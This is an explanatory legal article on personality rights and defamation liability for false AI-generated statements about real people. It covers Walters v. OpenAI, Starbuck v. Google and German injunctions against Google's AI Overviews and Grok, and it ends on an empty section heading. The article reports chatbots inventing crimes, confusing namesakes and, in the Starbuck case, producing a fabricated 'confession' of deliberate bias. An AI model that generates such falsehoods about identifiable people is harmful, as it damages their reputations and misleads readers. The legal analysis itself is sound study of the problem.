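# Personality rights and liability for AI-generated falsehoods about real people

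## What personality rights protect and how they differ from defamation law

Personality rights are private-law rights that protect a person's dignity, reputation, identity, image and private life against interference by anyone. They belong to the civil-law tradition, which is based on written codes and includes Germany, France, Switzerland and many other countries. Common-law countries such as the United States and England protect some of the same interests through defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that have damaged their reputation. Since chatbots came into general use, courts in both traditions have had to deal with false statements that no human wrote. Companies and associations have a narrower version, the corporate personality right, and several of the first German rulings on AI answers rest on it.

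### How a model comes to produce a falsehood about someone

A language model composes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training data and the text so far. This process does not include checking claims about people against a record. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in its defence to a Georgia court that AI-generated content "is probabilistic and not always factual", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*.

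Falsehoods about people arise in four main ways. One is invention from word patterns. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The version he used had no data recent enough to cover the suit. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Such accusations are common in legal complaints, so the model could write one without a source.

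Another is namesake confusion, where true facts about one person are attributed to someone else with a similar name. The technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 because its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the case to arbitration, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

AI assistants that retrieve and summarize web pages can distort what the pages say. A summary can turn an accusation into a conviction or confuse two companies in the same article. Such a distortion may have affected Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Google's AI-written search answer falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, and customers cancelled their contracts. Accounts of the case do not make clear which web page, if any, the error came from.

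Finally, an image model given a person's name or photograph can fabricate a picture of them in handcuffs or in bed with a stranger. The picture may contain no false sentence, yet a viewer can believe it shows something that happened.

Up to four parties can be involved in any of these. Suppose a laboratory, the developer, trains a language model and rents out access to it. A recruitment website that uses the model to write short profiles of job applicants is the deployer, because it offers the public a service that runs on the model. The recruiter who requests a profile and forwards it to a colleague is the user. If the colleague posts a screenshot on a social network, the network is the platform, a service that stores and shows what others post. One company can hold two of these roles, as Google does by training the Gemini models and running the Gemini chatbot.

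### A right that German judges built

*Personality Rights*, an entry in the Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law (Max-EuP), defines the German general personality right as an absolute right concerning a person's personality as a whole. "Absolute" means that it can be enforced against everyone, as ownership can, not only against a contract partner. The entry also calls it a "framework right". No statute defines its exact limits, so a court must weigh the interests on both sides before deciding whether an interference was unlawful.

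The *German Civil Code (BGB)*, in force since 1900, did not include a general right of personality. Section 823 requires anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another's "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right" to pay compensation. Claimants argued for decades that the "other rights" must include reputation and privacy, but the courts of the Empire, the Weimar Republic and the Nazi period essentially rejected this argument. Defamation remained a matter for the criminal courts, which could fine an offender but could not award the victim substantial damages. The Reichsgericht, the highest civil court until 1945, protected letters against publication only if they qualified for copyright.

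Germany's new constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, protects human dignity in Article 1 and the free development of one's personality in Article 2. Five years later the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1954) applied these protections to private law in the reader's letter case. A weekly had published an article on a banker's new bank and his political activity under the Nazi regime. On the banker's instructions, a lawyer wrote to demand a correction under press law. The weekly printed a shortened version of his letter among its "Letters from Readers", which made him look like a private supporter of his client. The appeal court dismissed the lawyer's claim because the false impression did not lower anyone's opinion of him.

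The BGH reversed. It held that the general personality right was now "a constitutionally guaranteed fundamental right", and that in principle only the author of a text may decide whether and in what form it reaches the public, since an altered version can spread a false picture of its author. It found that the publisher had no interest that outweighed the lawyer's, so the publisher had to retract.

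A second case resembles chatbot output even more closely. In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, about her private life. A freelance journalist had invented all of it, and the publisher had not checked whether the interview took place. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks. By then the publisher no longer disputed that section 823 covered personality. It argued instead that section 253 of the Code ruled out payment for non-material harm unless a statute allowed it, that no statute did, and that the judges had therefore made law that only parliament could make. The Federal Constitutional Court (1973) rejected the complaint, reasoning that judges may give effect to "law which emanates from the entire constitutional order" where the written rules fall short. The BGH had, however, limited the remedy to substantial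 injuries and sufficiently culpable conduct.

Legislators elsewhere, in Switzerland and China for example, wrote the right into their civil codes, so judges there start from a text.

### Where it departs from defamation

The clearest difference is that personality rights can be violated without damage to a person's reputation. The lawyer in the 1954 case won although nobody thought worse of him. In Delaware, for example, a defamation claimant must show that a statement was defamatory, that it was published to a third party, that it referred to the claimant, that the third party understood its defamatory character, and that the claimant was injured. A harmless fabrication does not meet the first requirement.

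Such a claim may still succeed in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) concerned the Social Democratic politician Erhard Eppler. A model speech written for his opponents' campaign attributed to him the aim of testing how much strain the economy could bear, which he denied ever having stated. The Court agreed that the remark did not touch his honour, but held that a false attribution can still infringe the right if it impairs a person's claim to define their own social image. The test is how the person sees themselves, regardless of what others think. Eppler lost because the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark and he bore the burden of proof. The same judgment lists other interests that earlier cases had brought under the right, including the private and intimate spheres, personal honour, and control over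 one's own image and speech. The right also protects commercial interests. In the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999), the BGH allowed compensation for culpable, unauthorised use of a name or picture, however mild the interference. A chatbot that attributes an invented but respectable opinion to someone may therefore infringe a personality right without defaming them.

Compensation under section 823 requires intention or negligence, but an order to stop does not. German courts base such orders on section 1004 of the Civil Code, which lets property owners demand that a disturbance stop and sue for a prohibition if further disturbance is likely. The courts apply this section to the personality right by analogy. A company that has taken every known precaution against false output can therefore still face an order. The claimant must show an unlawful interference and a risk of repetition, but need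 not show a lost job, lost customers or other damage.

England has moved in the opposite direction. Section 1 of its Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation for any claim. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, expects this requirement to be hard to meet when an AI answer reached only one reader, who did not believe it.

The two systems protect speakers differently. Common-law defamation has set defences such as truth and privilege, and in the United States the constitution also requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A German judge instead weighs the claimant's interest against the speaker's freedom of opinion under Article 5 of the Basic Law. The speaker often wins when the words express an opinion. Texas Law's *Tort Law*, a catalogue of translated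 German judgments, includes a 2000 decision in which an accusation of collusion over a merger counted as a value judgement and freedom of expression prevailed. Speakers fare much worse when they present falsehoods as fact. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980), freedom of opinion does not protect inaccurate quotation. Weighing case by case makes the result less predictable for a speaker, or a company running a chatbot, than a fixed defence would.

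### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 over the embezzlement claim. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, which ended the case without a trial.

She found that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts. The lawsuit was filed after ChatGPT's training data ended, and Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that the system produced fiction. He did not believe the accusation and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

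On fault, Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, arguing instead that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent in itself. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistaken output no matter how much care it took. She also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on this subject, and found no actual malice, given OpenAI's unrebutted expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors.

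On damages, Walters had conceded that he suffered none. He could not claim punitive damages either, since he had never asked for a retraction.

How far the ruling reaches depends mostly on the warnings. AEI, a Washington think tank, thinks it usefully rewards companies for being open about their products' defects. The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), notes that if standard disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this type are pointless. He adds that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Others doubt that disclaimers can protect companies this much. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) cites the American scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that a company cannot advertise a model's exam results and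 then tell a court that its output is "all just Jabberwocky". The doubters' argument is stronger for ordinary users, because Riehl was unusually wary and sat on the foundation's board, unlike people who look up a contractor in a search engine.

If Walters had asked a German court for an injunction, the findings on fault and damage would not have mattered, but the court would still have had to decide whether ChatGPT's text was a factual assertion about him. He would also have had to show a risk of repetition. He probably could not have won monetary compensation in Germany either, because a false statement read by one sceptical person is hardly a grave injury. Cason's worry about strict liability is weaker when the only consequence is an order not to repeat one false statement, though less so if the developer cannot reliably keep a model from repeating it.

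### Starbuck v. Google

A court has allowed the other leading American case to proceed. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after settling a similar suit against Meta. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but Bard's 2023 statements serve only as background evidence of what Google knew.

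In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. At that stage a Delaware judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks only whether success is possible. A discussion in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Adams rejected the first of Google's three arguments, that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, because a general description of recipients was enough. She rejected Google's objection on damages because Starbuck had alleged emotional distress, which suffices even in Tennessee, his home state, where the law does not presume damage.

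Actual malice was the harder question. As part of his case on it, Starbuck alleges that Google's own chatbot, when prompted, produced text stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's output is very weak proof, because a system that can invent a criminal record can also invent a confession or a user count. The letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025 look more promising for him. If they identified the falsehoods, and the responsible staff read them and did nothing while the output continued, that would be evidence of knowledge. Starbuck must eventually prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular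 people within the company had such knowledge.

Google relied on the Walters decision, but Adams distinguished it on several points. Cason had ruled on a full record, whereas the wording and placement of Google's warnings were not yet in evidence. Delaware law does not require that the recipient believed the statement. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known of the falsehood, while Starbuck says he gave notice beforehand. The two cases are more alike than the headlines suggest, because the Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's suit in January 2024 and ruled against him only after seeing the evidence.

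Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. Google's three arguments also did not include Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what others post. According to the Hoover discussion, the statute does not cover AI-generated content. The July opinion appears to be the latest ruling in the case. In mid-September, Calvert (2026) was still writing about the chatbot's supposed confession, in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

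## Showing that an output is an unlawful falsehood about an identifiable person

A claimant who wants a German court to stop a false AI output must prove what the system displayed and that readers would connect it with the claimant. The court then considers how an ordinary reader would understand the statement, whether it is a factual claim or an opinion and, if it is a factual claim, whether it is true. LG München I (2026), one of the two regional courts in Munich, addressed all of these questions in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26) on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

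### The two publishers

The claimants were a publishing house, which sells the titles of its twelve imprints through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, paid digital content that never became available and frequent changes of name. Under the heading "What you can do", it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" to people who typed in the shop's name.

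A second search on 26 January produced a differently worded overview, which added the accusation that the shop sent out bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that many people could not remember.

Google's AI had mixed up the publishers with other businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a company unconnected to the publishers, and the warning did not mention them. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

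Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and sees the novelty in the theory of liability, which treated the overviews as Google's own statements. Claimants can still fail on the falsehood itself, as these publishers did with two of their requests.

### Recording an answer that may not come back

In a trademark case about perfume imitations, a regional court in Berlin found that a search engine's AI writes its text anew for every query, so nobody can count on getting the same answer twice (LG Berlin II, 2026). A victim who waits a week may therefore be unable to reproduce the false statement. In the Munich case, Google did not admit that the two overviews had ever appeared, saying it had no knowledge of them. The court left open whether a company may plead ignorance about its own search engine. The publishers had filed emails between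 two men with the overviews attached, and a printout of the whole first results page from 10 February. This evidence was enough for a preliminary injunction, for which claimants need only make their facts credible, whereas a full trial requires proof.

In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the German lawyer Pfitzer (2026) advises victims to save screenshots showing the search term, date and time. He draws this advice from a case that Aachen Regional Court decided on 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26). The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June. On 28 August a colleague told him about the text that appeared when someone entered his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties) in Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine where an AI writes longer answers. According to the text, he had been released from his duties, had a criminal conviction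 and had gone through several employment lawsuits. These details were about another former professor. A search with other terms brought up similar texts, and the court prohibited three versions. Repeating the search with different words and keeping every result is therefore useful.

The linked pages are also worth saving. The Munich judges treated the accusation about telephone calls as untrue largely because it evidently came from the law firm's warning about somebody else.

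Google also argued in Munich that the requests were too vague, since they specified neither the search terms nor the underlying sources. The court disagreed, because the publishers had asked for a ban on certain statements "as shown below", followed by images of the two overviews, and this defined the scope of the ban without the search terms. LG Berlin II likewise rejected the argument that a claimant must list every link and web address shown beside the text. This would be necessary only if the claimant wanted to forbid the use of particular search results. Claimants still have reason to keep the prompt, because it is part of the context in which a reader met the words. A reader will understand an invented crime differently in reply to a question about a person's career than in reply to a request for a satirical sketch.

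### Who recognises the person, and who is reading

Google objected that the overviews did not name the publishing house and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The court answered in two sentences that the overview of 20 January named both, so readers could recognise them. The name of its shop was enough to identify the publishing house, and a mention in brackets was enough for the subsidiary, even though the overview spelled it "GeraMont". The text of 26 January mentioned only the shop, so the subsidiary's injunction does not cover that text.

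In a case of confused identity like the Aachen one, a reader who enters the doctor's name and gets an answer under that name will take it to be about him, even though someone could argue that the text is really about the other professor. An answer that gave a profession, a town and an employer but no name would be a harder case, which neither court had to consider.

The Munich judges based their jurisdiction on the publishers' registered office in Munich, as the centre of the publishers' interests, and on people in Germany being able to call up the overviews. They did not ask how many people had read them. In Aachen, the doctor's colleague saw the answer before he did.

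No ruling appears to settle whether a chatbot's falsehood infringes the right if only the person it concerns sees it, in a private conversation. There is a good argument that it does not yet do so, because a company's personality right protects its standing in the eyes of others, and the claim to define one's own social image, on which Erhard Eppler relied in 1980, also presupposes an audience. But the Munich court counted as an infringer anyone whose conduct gives reason to fear an interference, as well as anyone who has caused one. On that view, the private answer would be evidence of what the next person to ask might read. The strength of this evidence depends on the system. An answer to a short, neutral question is likely to recur for others, whereas one that came after an hour of conversation may depend on what the claimant typed.

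A claimant's safest course is to have a helper ask the same question from the helper's own account. It should not matter much that the helper knows the answer is false, since German courts look to a general audience rather than one reader's belief.

### What the reader understands, and whether warnings help

The Munich judges started from the Federal Constitutional Court's test, under which a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take it to mean, judged first by its wording and then by any context readers could perceive. The victim's own reading does not count, and neither does the speaker's intention, so the test needs no adjustment for AI.

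Vague wording can work against the operator. According to the overview of 26 January, the bills followed a supposed telephone call that many people could not remember. The judges took this to mean that the shop charged for services based on calls that had not happened, or had not happened in that way. They considered this reading "by no means far-fetched" and prohibited the statement on that basis.

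Google's main argument about readers was that they know not to rely on the overview, because the links show that it summarises other people's pages and readers know they must check AI-generated information. The court accepted that this might be true but gave several reasons why it did not help Google. The overview went beyond the linked pages, none of which connected the publishers with the other businesses. People who make a false statement are not normally excused because a reader could disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, whose headlines many people read without opening the paper, and to teasers on websites. An AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and the judges found no hint in it that the content might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

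Because the judges relied partly on the absence of a notice, a company might try to escape the ruling by putting a clear warning next to every answer. The judges evidently gave no weight to the box of source information that opened from a three-dot menu, but a visible warning would be part of the context and could influence how readers understand the text. However, a general notice that AI can make mistakes only informs readers that some statements may be false. It does not tell them that a sentence about a particular doctor's conviction is not a statement of fact. A newspaper could not protect itself by printing such a notice on every page.

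The Georgia court gave warnings much more weight in Walters's case, but the only reader there was a journalist who did not believe the answer. LG Berlin II ruled in the search engine's favour, but it was deciding whether the operator used the perfume brands in its own commercial communication, which is a requirement of trademark law but not of the personality right.

### Sorting facts from opinions

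A statement is a factual assertion if evidence can show it to be true or false. An opinion expresses the speaker's own attitude to its content. If separating fact from opinion would distort the meaning, and the evaluation predominates, courts treat the whole statement as an opinion to protect free expression. A person must usually tolerate true statements of fact, even unpleasant ones, but not false ones that damage their reputation. For opinions, courts weigh the personality right against the speaker's freedom of expression.

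The publishing house asked the court to prohibit ten statements. Its subsidiary asked the court to prohibit the same statements except those about the telephone calls.

| Statement about the publishers | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They commit scams or dubious practices, are known for them, or there are signs of them | Opinion | Prohibited |
| They are connected with two other named businesses | Fact | Prohibited |
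| They lure customers into "subscription traps" | Opinion | Prohibited |
| They bill for services after telephone calls that did not take place (publishing house only) | Fact | Prohibited |
| They demand money from customers who have already paid | Fact | Prohibited |
| They often change names and web addresses to make themselves harder to trace | Fact | Prohibited |
| They do not unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Fact | Prohibited |
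| Nobody can reach them by telephone, and they ignore letters | Fact | Prohibited |
| They work with a certain debt-collection agency | Fact | Refused |
| They sell subscriptions by dubious means and engage in debt collection | None, since the court found it in neither overview | Refused |

The alleged connection with the other businesses was the easiest statement to classify as fact or opinion, since it either exists or does not. "Known for dubious business practices" mixes the two. It implies that a fairly large group of people is aware of something, which is a factual claim, but "dubious" is an evaluation, and the judges classed the phrase as an opinion for that reason. They also classed "subscription traps" as an opinion. That is debatable, because the claimants themselves explained the phrase as customers taking out paid subscriptions without knowing it, and a court could hear evidence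 on whether that happened.

A comparison with the same chamber's ruling on human journalism also shows how uncertain the line between fact and opinion can be. LG München I's *Resozialisierungsinteresse und Berichterstattung über lange zurückliegende Straftaten* (2025), which went to appeal, concerned press reports on the founder of a parrot-conservation association. The chamber treated the suggestion that he had commercial motives as an opinion because a person's motives largely cannot be checked objectively. Yet in 2026 it classed the AI Overview's claim that the publishers changed names *in order to* make themselves harder to trace as a fact, though that claim is also about a motive. Since name changes are easy to check and motives are not, a claimant would do well to challenge the two parts separately.

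The typical AI falsehood about a doctor or other individual is easier to classify. The Aachen court had no difficulty classifying claims of release from duties, conviction and dismissal, because evidence can show whether each happened.

### Who must prove the truth

Normally the claimant has to show that a statement is false. The publishers showed that they had no connection with the other businesses by filing a sworn statement, and Google offered nothing specific in reply. The doctor in Aachen also gave a sworn statement, and the judges there already knew that the criminal case had been against somebody else.

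The burden of proof shifts to the speaker when a factual claim could seriously damage a reputation. The rule comes from section 186 of the Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to assert or spread a fact that may lower another person in public opinion, unless that fact is demonstrably true. The speaker therefore loses if the truth remains unclear, and civil courts have applied the same rule to claims for an injunction. The rule also has a practical basis, since someone accused of ignoring letters can hardly prove that they answered every one, whereas the accuser ought to have some ground for the accusation.

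Under this rule, Google lost on four of the statements: the repeated demands for payment, the name changes, the locked content and the unanswered letters. Google had filed customer reviews and forum posts that complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders, poor service, and changing names and web addresses. The judges replied that a claim is not credible just because it appears in reviews by unknown users, especially since review portals check reviews only after a complaint. They also noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims.

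The publishers did not have to prove that their customer service was good, and the injunction does not establish that it was. Some of the reviews may have been accurate. Google's difficulty was that the overview presented complaints as facts about how the company behaves. Google could more easily have defended a sentence reporting that customers on a particular portal complain of late deliveries, because it could have produced the reviews.

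The request about the debt-collection agency failed for the opposite reason. Many respectable companies use such agencies, so the claim does not damage a reputation enough to shift the burden. The publishers therefore had to make it credible that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not cover the point. If the claim was false, they could probably have avoided this by adding one sentence to the statement.

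The same distinction limits the advantage of personality rights over defamation law, because the victim of an invented but harmless attribution still bears the burden of proof, as Eppler did. A professor whom a chatbot accuses of theft is thus in a better procedural position than one whom it credits with a book she did not write.

The reason for refusing the last request is less convincing. According to the judges, the statement about selling subscriptions by dubious means and collecting debts appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. They would prohibit an implied statement only if it is a factual claim that readers would unavoidably infer, because speakers cannot be expected to foresee and reject every possible inference. That principle is sound, but the overview of 20 January, reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a "known scam"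 that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and engages in debt collection. The judges may have thought that this sentence described the scam and not the publishers, but they did not say so, and the same sentence warns readers about Verlagshaus24 by name.

### When an opinion loses its protection

German law protects opinions even when they are exaggerated, emotional or unfounded. When a court weighs an opinion against someone's personality right, however, it considers whether the speaker drew the opinion from true facts or made it up. The accusation of dubious practices attacked the core of the publishers' business and rested mainly on a link with the other companies that did not exist, so it deserved much less protection. The accusation of "subscription traps" also deserved little protection, because the reviews Google had submitted were about poor performance, not about customers unknowingly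 subscribing.

In the parrot case, by contrast, the chamber ruled for the journalists and let their opinions stand. They had attributed accusations to their sources, admitted that they could not prove one point, repeatedly asked the association for its side, and collected enough material to support a suspicion of commercial motives. The AI Overview also contained cautious words such as "alleged", but cautious wording does not make up for a false factual basis.

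The Munich judges mentioned a March 2026 decision of the Federal Court of Justice under which a critical evaluation can be lawful even if the speaker gives no checkable reasons. They distinguished that case because the overview gave reasons, which were false. An AI output that called a company dubious without explanation might therefore be harder to challenge in court than one that gave false reasons, even though the reasons would let readers find the mistake.

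Another reason the judges gave Google's opinion little weight was that the opinion in the overview came mainly from an AI. An algorithm had produced it, and it did not express a conviction that any person had formed. The judges accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can in principle rely on freedom of opinion under Article 5 of the Basic Law. But they reasoned that by offering AI search, Google was chiefly pursuing its business and only secondarily, if at all, taking part in public debate.

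This argument has some force, since freedom of opinion exists largely so that people can take positions without fear, and no one at Google had taken a position on a publisher of railway magazines. But it fits poorly with the rest of the judgment. The court held Google liable because the overview was Google's own statement, then gave that statement less weight because nobody at Google meant it. These positions can be reconciled, because an order to stop depends on who caused the interference and not on what anyone believed, but the judges did not explain this. Commercial purpose is also a weak ground, since newspapers are commercial too. Finally, the court left out of the balance everyone's right under Article 5 to inform themselves from generally accessible sources, although users are the people who most want a frank answer about an online shop.

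None of this would have made the overviews lawful, because their factual basis was false. The discount would matter if an AI fairly summarised genuine complaints and concluded that a company's service was poor. If a court gave that conclusion little weight merely because software wrote it, companies could suppress accurate criticism that they would have to tolerate from a journalist or a customer.

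## When the company running the service answers for its output

The two publishers could win their case in Munich only if Google was the right company to sue. Google argued that it was not, because a search engine automatically displays what other people have published. Long before chatbots existed, German courts distinguished companies that speak for themselves from those that pass on other people's words. The rulings on AI answers mostly concern whether an AI feature's output counts as the company's own speech or as other people's words passed on.

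### Direct and indirect infringers

German courts call the person who must stop an interference the *Störer*, or infringer. A direct infringer causes the interference by their own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false report. An indirect infringer willingly contributes to someone else's interference. Supporting or exploiting another person's independent act is enough, provided the contributor had the legal power to prevent it. The usual example is a company that hosts a stranger's blog.

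Direct and indirect infringers can both be liable without being at fault. But almost every internet company contributes to something unlawful, so courts hold an indirect infringer liable only if it breached a duty to check, and that duty normally begins with a specific complaint. The classification matters to someone who finds that a search engine has been showing a false conviction next to his name for months. A direct infringer has been in the wrong since the first day, whereas an indirect infringer is in the wrong only if it fails to act after he complains, and it can argue that his complaint was not clear enough.

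A company can also become responsible for words it did not write by adopting them (*Zu-eigen-Machen*). Under the case law of the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, this happens when a company outwardly takes responsibility for the content on its site. Judges decide this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user who considers all the circumstances, and the BGH wants them to be cautious about finding that a company has adopted content. A restaurant guide that rewrites its readers' reviews and prints them as its own verdicts would probably meet the test, but a forum that simply displays readers' reviews would not.

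### Two rulings about search engines

Both sides in the Munich case relied on two BGH rulings that courts now use to assess AI answers. The earlier ruling, of 14 May 2013 (VI ZR 269/12), was about autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a person types. A businessman and his company objected because Google added "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to his name.

As LG München I recounts the ruling, the BGH did not accept that autocomplete was purely technical, automatic and passive. Google processed users' queries in its own program, which formed the word combinations, so Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions as its own. But the BGH did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance, because Google's contribution was partly an omission, and responsibility for an omission extends only as far as prevention is possible and reasonable. For autocomplete, that responsibility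 normally begins when the operator learns of a possible infringement.

The ruling of 27 February 2018 (VI ZR 489/16) was about ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop listing pages on which forum users had insulted them. The BGH held that a search engine does not have to check the legality of pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten a business model that the law accepts and society wants. A search engine also has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages, so it usually cannot establish the facts. It therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of an infringement that is obvious and clearly recognisable at first sight.

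The 2018 ruling favours an AI company if its product is just a new way of listing pages. The 2013 autocomplete ruling helps claimants because the BGH treated a combination of words that no human had chosen as the operator's own content, but it also helps companies because the operator did not have to act until somebody complained. Arguing that a company is responsible for AI text from its first display because the text is its own content therefore goes further than the BGH did.

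### Answering for what the software publishes

The regional court in Kiel took that further step in 2024 (6 O 151/23), in a case that did not involve a chatbot. A business-information portal collected official notices about companies and published them automatically. Its software matched a notice to the wrong firm, and the portal falsely reported that this firm was to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The portal's operator argued that no human had taken part in the process. The court still treated the operator as a direct infringer because it had deliberately used its own software to publish the information.

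The mistake closely resembles those language models make when they confuse people who share a name. The portal's software followed matching rules that someone had written, whereas nobody writes the individual associations in a language model. That difference should matter little for an order to stop. Causation in this area of law excludes only consequences that nobody could reasonably have expected, and it is common knowledge that language models invent things.

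A year later LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, ruled on a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 Grok replied to a user's post in German with a list of institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a note that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for a preliminary injunction.

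The court granted it on 23 September 2025 (324 O 461/25) without a hearing. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show credibly that it was true. The company could comment but submitted nothing on this point. The judges did not believe that users of X discount a statement merely because an AI wrote it. They thought the opposite more likely, since Grok described its answers as based on facts.

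The court dealt with responsibility in two sentences, holding that the company was responsible for AI-written statements on an account it operated, and that by presenting them there it had "at any rate" adopted them. The phrase "at any rate" leaves open whether adoption was necessary. Adoption fits awkwardly here because the doctrine is meant for content that someone else supplied, and nobody else had written Grok's reply. The company's operation of the account is the better explanation, because a company that runs an account under its product's name and lets software write the posts is publishing them.

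The Hamburg judges did not mention the autocomplete ruling or make liability depend on a prior complaint. Of the German rulings on language models, theirs comes closest to holding a company liable from the first post, but it also contains the least reasoning. Its setting limits it too, because a post on a named account, visible to everyone in the thread, looks much more like a publication than a private answer in a chat window does. The legal database that published the order lists its finality as unknown.

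### Why the Munich judges saw Google's own words

LG München I ruled on Google's AI overviews, which do look like search results, and it gave much fuller reasons. It first considered their form. A result list shows links with short extracts from the pages, whereas the overviews opened with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that came from none of the linked pages, and told readers what to do. The judges concluded that Google's AI had evaluated the material and presented it in its own words and order.

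The judges gave the most weight to the overview's content. The connection with the other businesses was invented in the overview, which also contained a claim of frequent switching between those names. Neither claim appeared on any linked page. The judges added that an ordinary search for the shop would probably not have shown the law firm's warning about somebody else, and certainly not at the top.

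The court also relied on Google's control over the AI. Google had introduced it and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Because Google was both the developer and the deployer, the judges did not have to decide which role mattered.

The judges then explained why the 2018 ruling did not help Google. That ruling protected search engines partly because they cannot investigate what strangers write, but Google can check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages the AI drew on. It also protected search engines because the internet is unusable without them. Many people may find overviews convenient, but they do not need them because they can use ordinary links. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they offered no details or evidence.

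Finally, the court pointed out that requiring Google to act only on obvious infringements would leave a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation, and Google could leave the text online whenever its falsity became clear only after a closer look, so the victim of a plausible falsehood would have nobody to sue. The usual procedure for hosted content would not help either, because a German host normally has to pass a serious complaint on to the author and ask for a response, and an AI answer has no author.

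The argument about the gap is convincing for inventions and confusions, which are the typical AI falsehoods. It is much weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a web page, because the victim can sue the page's owner if the owner can be found. The court's point about checking is also weaker there, because checking the overview against its source would reveal no discrepancy. The court's other reasons would still apply, because the AI would still have chosen the words and Google would still control the AI, but it remains open whether those reasons are enough on their own.

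The reasoning also accounts for ordinary search results better than for autocomplete. People can use the internet without autocomplete as easily as without AI Overviews, yet in 2013 the BGH did not require Google to act on suggestions until someone complained. The Munich judges replied that a suggested search term is only part of a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. The difference is real, since a reader who sees "fraud" as a suggestion learns at most that there may be some connection, while a reader of the overview gets a complete accusation. That explains why the overview does more harm, but not quite why Google should have to notice the harm without a complaint.

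The judges seem to have recognised this difficulty. After classing Google as a direct infringer, they remarked that one might require a check only after somebody has pointed out a possible infringement. They left the question open because Google had not compared the text with its sources even after the publishers complained. They firmly rejected only the limit to obvious infringements. A direct infringer needs no warning, so the remark is hard to reconcile with that classification. It also means that a higher court could uphold the injunction because Google ignored the complaints, without accepting that Google is liable for every overview from the moment it appears.

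### The doctor in Aachen

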